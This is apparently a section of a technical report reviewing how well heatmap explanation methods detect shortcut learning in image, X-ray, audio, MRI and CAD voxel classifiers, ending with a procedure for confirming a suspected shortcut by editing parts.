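Researchers later planted shortcuts in training data and tested whether heatmaps revealed them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network had learned the shortcut, because it predicted the matching animal for 97% of backgrounds that contained no animal.

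They compared its heatmaps with a mask that covered only the background, using SSIM, the similarity index from the weight-scrambling tests. The index was 0.62 for plain gradients, 0.65 for LRP with the epsilon rule and 0.59 for LIME, compared with almost zero for random noise. These methods therefore marked the background. The index is a rough guide, though, because squaring the SmoothGrad maps lowered it from 0.63 to 0.063 without changing which pixels had the largest values.

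In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model highlighted unexpected regions, but some still recommended it.

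Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished between a shortcut that the user already suspects and one that the user doesn't know about. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they defined a spurious score:

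spurious score = share of inputs that switch to class j when the shortcut is added,

counting only inputs that lack the shortcut and that the network does not already assign to class j. Networks above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and networks below 0.1 for every shortcut and class counted as normal.

The table shows how closely plain gradient maps of tagged images matched a mask of the tag, again measured by SSIM:

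| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps matched the tag better for the network that ignored it than for the network that used it. Heat on a suspicious mark is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the mark. All the heatmap methods in the study also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

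For unknown shortcuts, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag. On hand X-rays, the plain-gradient maps had a similarity of only 0.37. But maps from two sound networks can also differ. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, trained networks on the same data from different random starting points, and their maps correlated at only 0.52. Someone who sees an unusual map therefore cannot tell whether it comes from a shortcut or from ordinary variation.

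Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate models. Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The median was 2 only among participants who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user chooses.

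### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without. A separate classifier then learned to tell from a single integrated-gradients map whether the network had been trained with the shortcut.

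One shortcut was a small square in the top left corner. The classifier was right for 80% of maps from networks it had not seen on one set of images, and 100% on another. In the second set, it was right even for images that lacked the square and came from classes whose images had never contained it. People see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

However, the classifier had learned from 140 labelled networks. A company usually has one network and doesn't know the shortcut, so it can't train such a detector. The result shows that the information exists, but not that a developer could extract it.

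Some more recent experiments vary the share of training images that contain the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to different shares of one class's training images. As the share grew, more of the pixels ranked most important lay inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the share from 0% to 100%, which tests whether a heatmap reflects how much the network relies on a shortcut, not just whether it does.

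*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of different networks with statistical tests. The method could work for voxel grids if all the parts are oriented the same way.

An automated search for learned shortcuts worked well in one audio study. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds, and the networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three of those four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms.

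### Brain scans as a 3D test

The closest 3D evidence comes from brain scans. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained 3D convolutional networks on 990 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people. They trained separate networks on whole heads and on scans from which software had removed everything but the brain. They also reduced the grey values to 0 and 1, which turns a scan into a voxel grid like those used for CAD parts. The table shows accuracy with the highest of their three thresholds for this conversion:

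| Input | Grey values | Zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Brain only | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Removing the grey values from the brain-only scans did not lower accuracy, so a network can do this task from shape alone. LRP maps highlighted the contours of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues conclude that removing the skull created a shortcut.

The evidence that the networks used shape is stronger than the evidence that they used a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline can contain real signs of the disease. Accuracy also rose to 78.0% on whole heads once the grey values were gone, so much of the improvement did not require removing the skull. Each kind of scan had its own network, so the comparison doesn't directly show what any one network used. A more direct test would keep one trained network and change only the outline of the brain.

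A second study, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), applied SpRAy to 3D networks. It compared a network trained on brain-only scans with one trained on whole-head scans but rewarded for placing relevance inside the brain. The two networks had similar accuracies (77.0% and 75.9%), but their heatmaps formed different groups.

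Alignment also affected the groups. The second network's groups matched the division between patients and healthy people only after the researchers warped the maps to a standard brain. For the first network, warping merged previously separate groups, possibly because it hid features tied to position. Maps of CAD parts are therefore worth grouping twice, once in their original positions and once after alignment.

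### From heatmap to verdict

To conclude from a heatmap that a network learned the wrong thing, one has to accept four premises:

1. The map reflects what the network computes.
2. The network uses the feature that a person sees in the highlighted region.
3. The parts examined are typical.
4. The feature does not belong to the intended task.

One premise is that the map reflects the network. Faithfulness tests can support this, but Klein and colleagues found that the tests often disagree with each other. The dog photographs are a direct counterexample, since a network that ignored the tag still had maps that matched the tag well.

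A heatmap highlights a place in the input but doesn't show which property of that place the network uses, so the network may not be using the feature a viewer sees there. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a highlighted wave in a heart recording, where the network might use the wave's height, shape or timing. The maps of drilled holes were ambiguous in the same way.

A network can also be right to use a feature that is unrelated to the label on its own. Suppose the grade depends on a part's height, and the parts sit at random levels in the voxel grid. The position of the base is unrelated to the grade, but the network has to subtract it from the position of the top to find the height, so a correct map would highlight the base. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists gradients, LRP and LIME among the methods that assign importance to them.

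**The parts examined must be typical.** Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag, so someone who examined five at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 photographs, the chance falls to about 1%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing examples whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. For 3D shapes, this requires features that can be compared across parts, such as named CAD faces. The conclusion also applies only to the network tested, because a retrained one may use other features.

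Deciding whether a feature is unintended requires knowledge of the task, which the heatmap does not contain. For example, the brain's outline could be a trace of the software, a sign of disease or both. Combining two collections into one data set creates a similar problem, because the network may learn to recognise which collection a sample came from. *SE3D* avoids this by using clean voxel models of single objects, and argues that the network can then learn only from the object. But the object can contain a shortcut, such as a supplier's registration tab.

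Sensible-looking heatmaps are even weaker evidence that a network is sound. The network may rely on features that leave no distinct mark on the heatmap, such as a blurred background or the overall size of a part. Developers can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

### What the impossibility theorems deny

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on the first step from map to network. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

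- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, have both properties. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME lack at least one of them, as does LRP's basic rule in networks with biases.

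Two networks with one input each show the problem. Let the baseline input be 0 and the actual input 1. The first network's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 between them. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the actual input and keeps falling beyond it. Both scores are 1 higher at the actual input than at the baseline, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both networks. But a slight increase in the input raises the first score and lowers the second.

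Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every kind of local behaviour a user might want to distinguish, provided the networks can represent fairly simple functions made of linear pieces. For any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In a test of whether a network responds to a feature, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Both are worst-case values over all the networks considered. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no test based on these attributions can guarantee a better combination.

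The theorems show that, without further knowledge of the network or its training, a complete and linear attribution cannot guarantee a correct answer about nearby inputs. This does not mean that every map is wrong. The theorems also assume continuous inputs, so they apply to point coordinates but not to voxels, which have only two possible values. The problem can still arise on a voxel grid, as in the five-voxel strip, where integrated gradients with an empty baseline missed the hole.

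Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, which are not worst cases, on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could predict if a small change in an input would raise the output, and if the change would have a large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they provide little evidence on whether a heatmap can find an important flange.

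Their remedy is to change the input many times and run the network each time. If its output can change by at most L per unit of input, n random changes of up to δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting the effect of one input. For ten pixels together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. Testing every combination of voxels is therefore impractical. A heatmap can narrow the search to a few features, and editing those features then provides evidence of whether the network relies on them.

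### From heatmap to edited part

For a network that grades CAD parts, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Set aside parts that played no role in training.** Include some from another supplier or design office if possible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) warns that validation and test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training data.
2. **Compute heatmaps for a few hundred parts.** Include every grade and both correct and incorrect predictions, and explain the same kind of score each time.
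3. **Group the maps.** Look at the average map of each group and at several individual parts, including any that fit no group.
4. **Write down a hypothesis.** It should name a property and a direction, such as "a deeper hole lowers the grade", not just a place.
5. **Edit the CAD models.** Fill the hole, move the fillet (a rounded edge) or remove the mark. Where possible, also add the feature to parts that lack it. For comparison, make an edit of similar size somewhere else.
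6. **Convert the edited parts in the same way as the originals and run the network.** Record the change in score and the number of parts that change grade.

If every hard-to-grip part in a data set has a small cube, 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, in one corner of the grid, and no easy part does, a heatmap of an easy part is unlikely to reveal whether the network relies on the cube. The evidence in an easy part is the cube's absence, and both LIME and the usual LRP rules give empty voxels a value of zero. The developer should therefore examine the hard parts and explain the score for "hard". This follows Adebayo and colleagues' advice to use inputs that contain the suspected shortcut and to explain the class that goes with it.

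Even then, each method's known weaknesses can hide the cube. The cube fills only about 5% of a cell in a 4 × 4 × 4 Grad-CAM map, it may share a LIME segment with part of a wall, and the gradient at the cube may be zero if a flange alone is enough for the grade "hard".

Suppose many of the maps highlight the corner anyway. The table shows what the edits might reveal about three networks. The numbers are invented, and each is how many of 200 held-out parts the network graded "hard". The easy parts are those the network graded "easy" before the edit.

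| Parts and edit | Uses only the cube | Cube or flange is enough | Uses only the flange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard parts, unedited | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Hard parts, cube removed | 6 | 190 | 190 |
| Easy parts, cube added | 194 | 194 | 4 |
| Easy parts, cube added in another corner | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the cube reveals the first network's reliance on it but not the second's, because the flange is enough to keep most of the second network's grades unchanged. Adding the cube reveals the reliance in both networks. Both have a spurious score of 194/200 = 0.97, compared with 0.02 for the third network.

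If the software scales each part to fill the grid, a cube outside the part's outline makes everything else smaller, and the grade could change because of the new scale rather than the cube. A cube in the other corner serves as a control because it has a similar effect on the scale, but it is safest to keep the original part's scale and position for every edited version.

On the unedited parts, the third network looks worst, although it is the only one that ignores the cube. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar reversal with real text. A classifier trained on raw newsgroup posts had 94.0% accuracy on the original test set, while one trained on a cleaned version had 88.6%. On newly collected web pages, their accuracies were 57.3% and 69.0%, respectively.

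Once the edits confirm the shortcut, the developer can remove the cubes from the training parts and train a new network. That network needs its own heatmaps and edits, because it may have learned a different shortcut.
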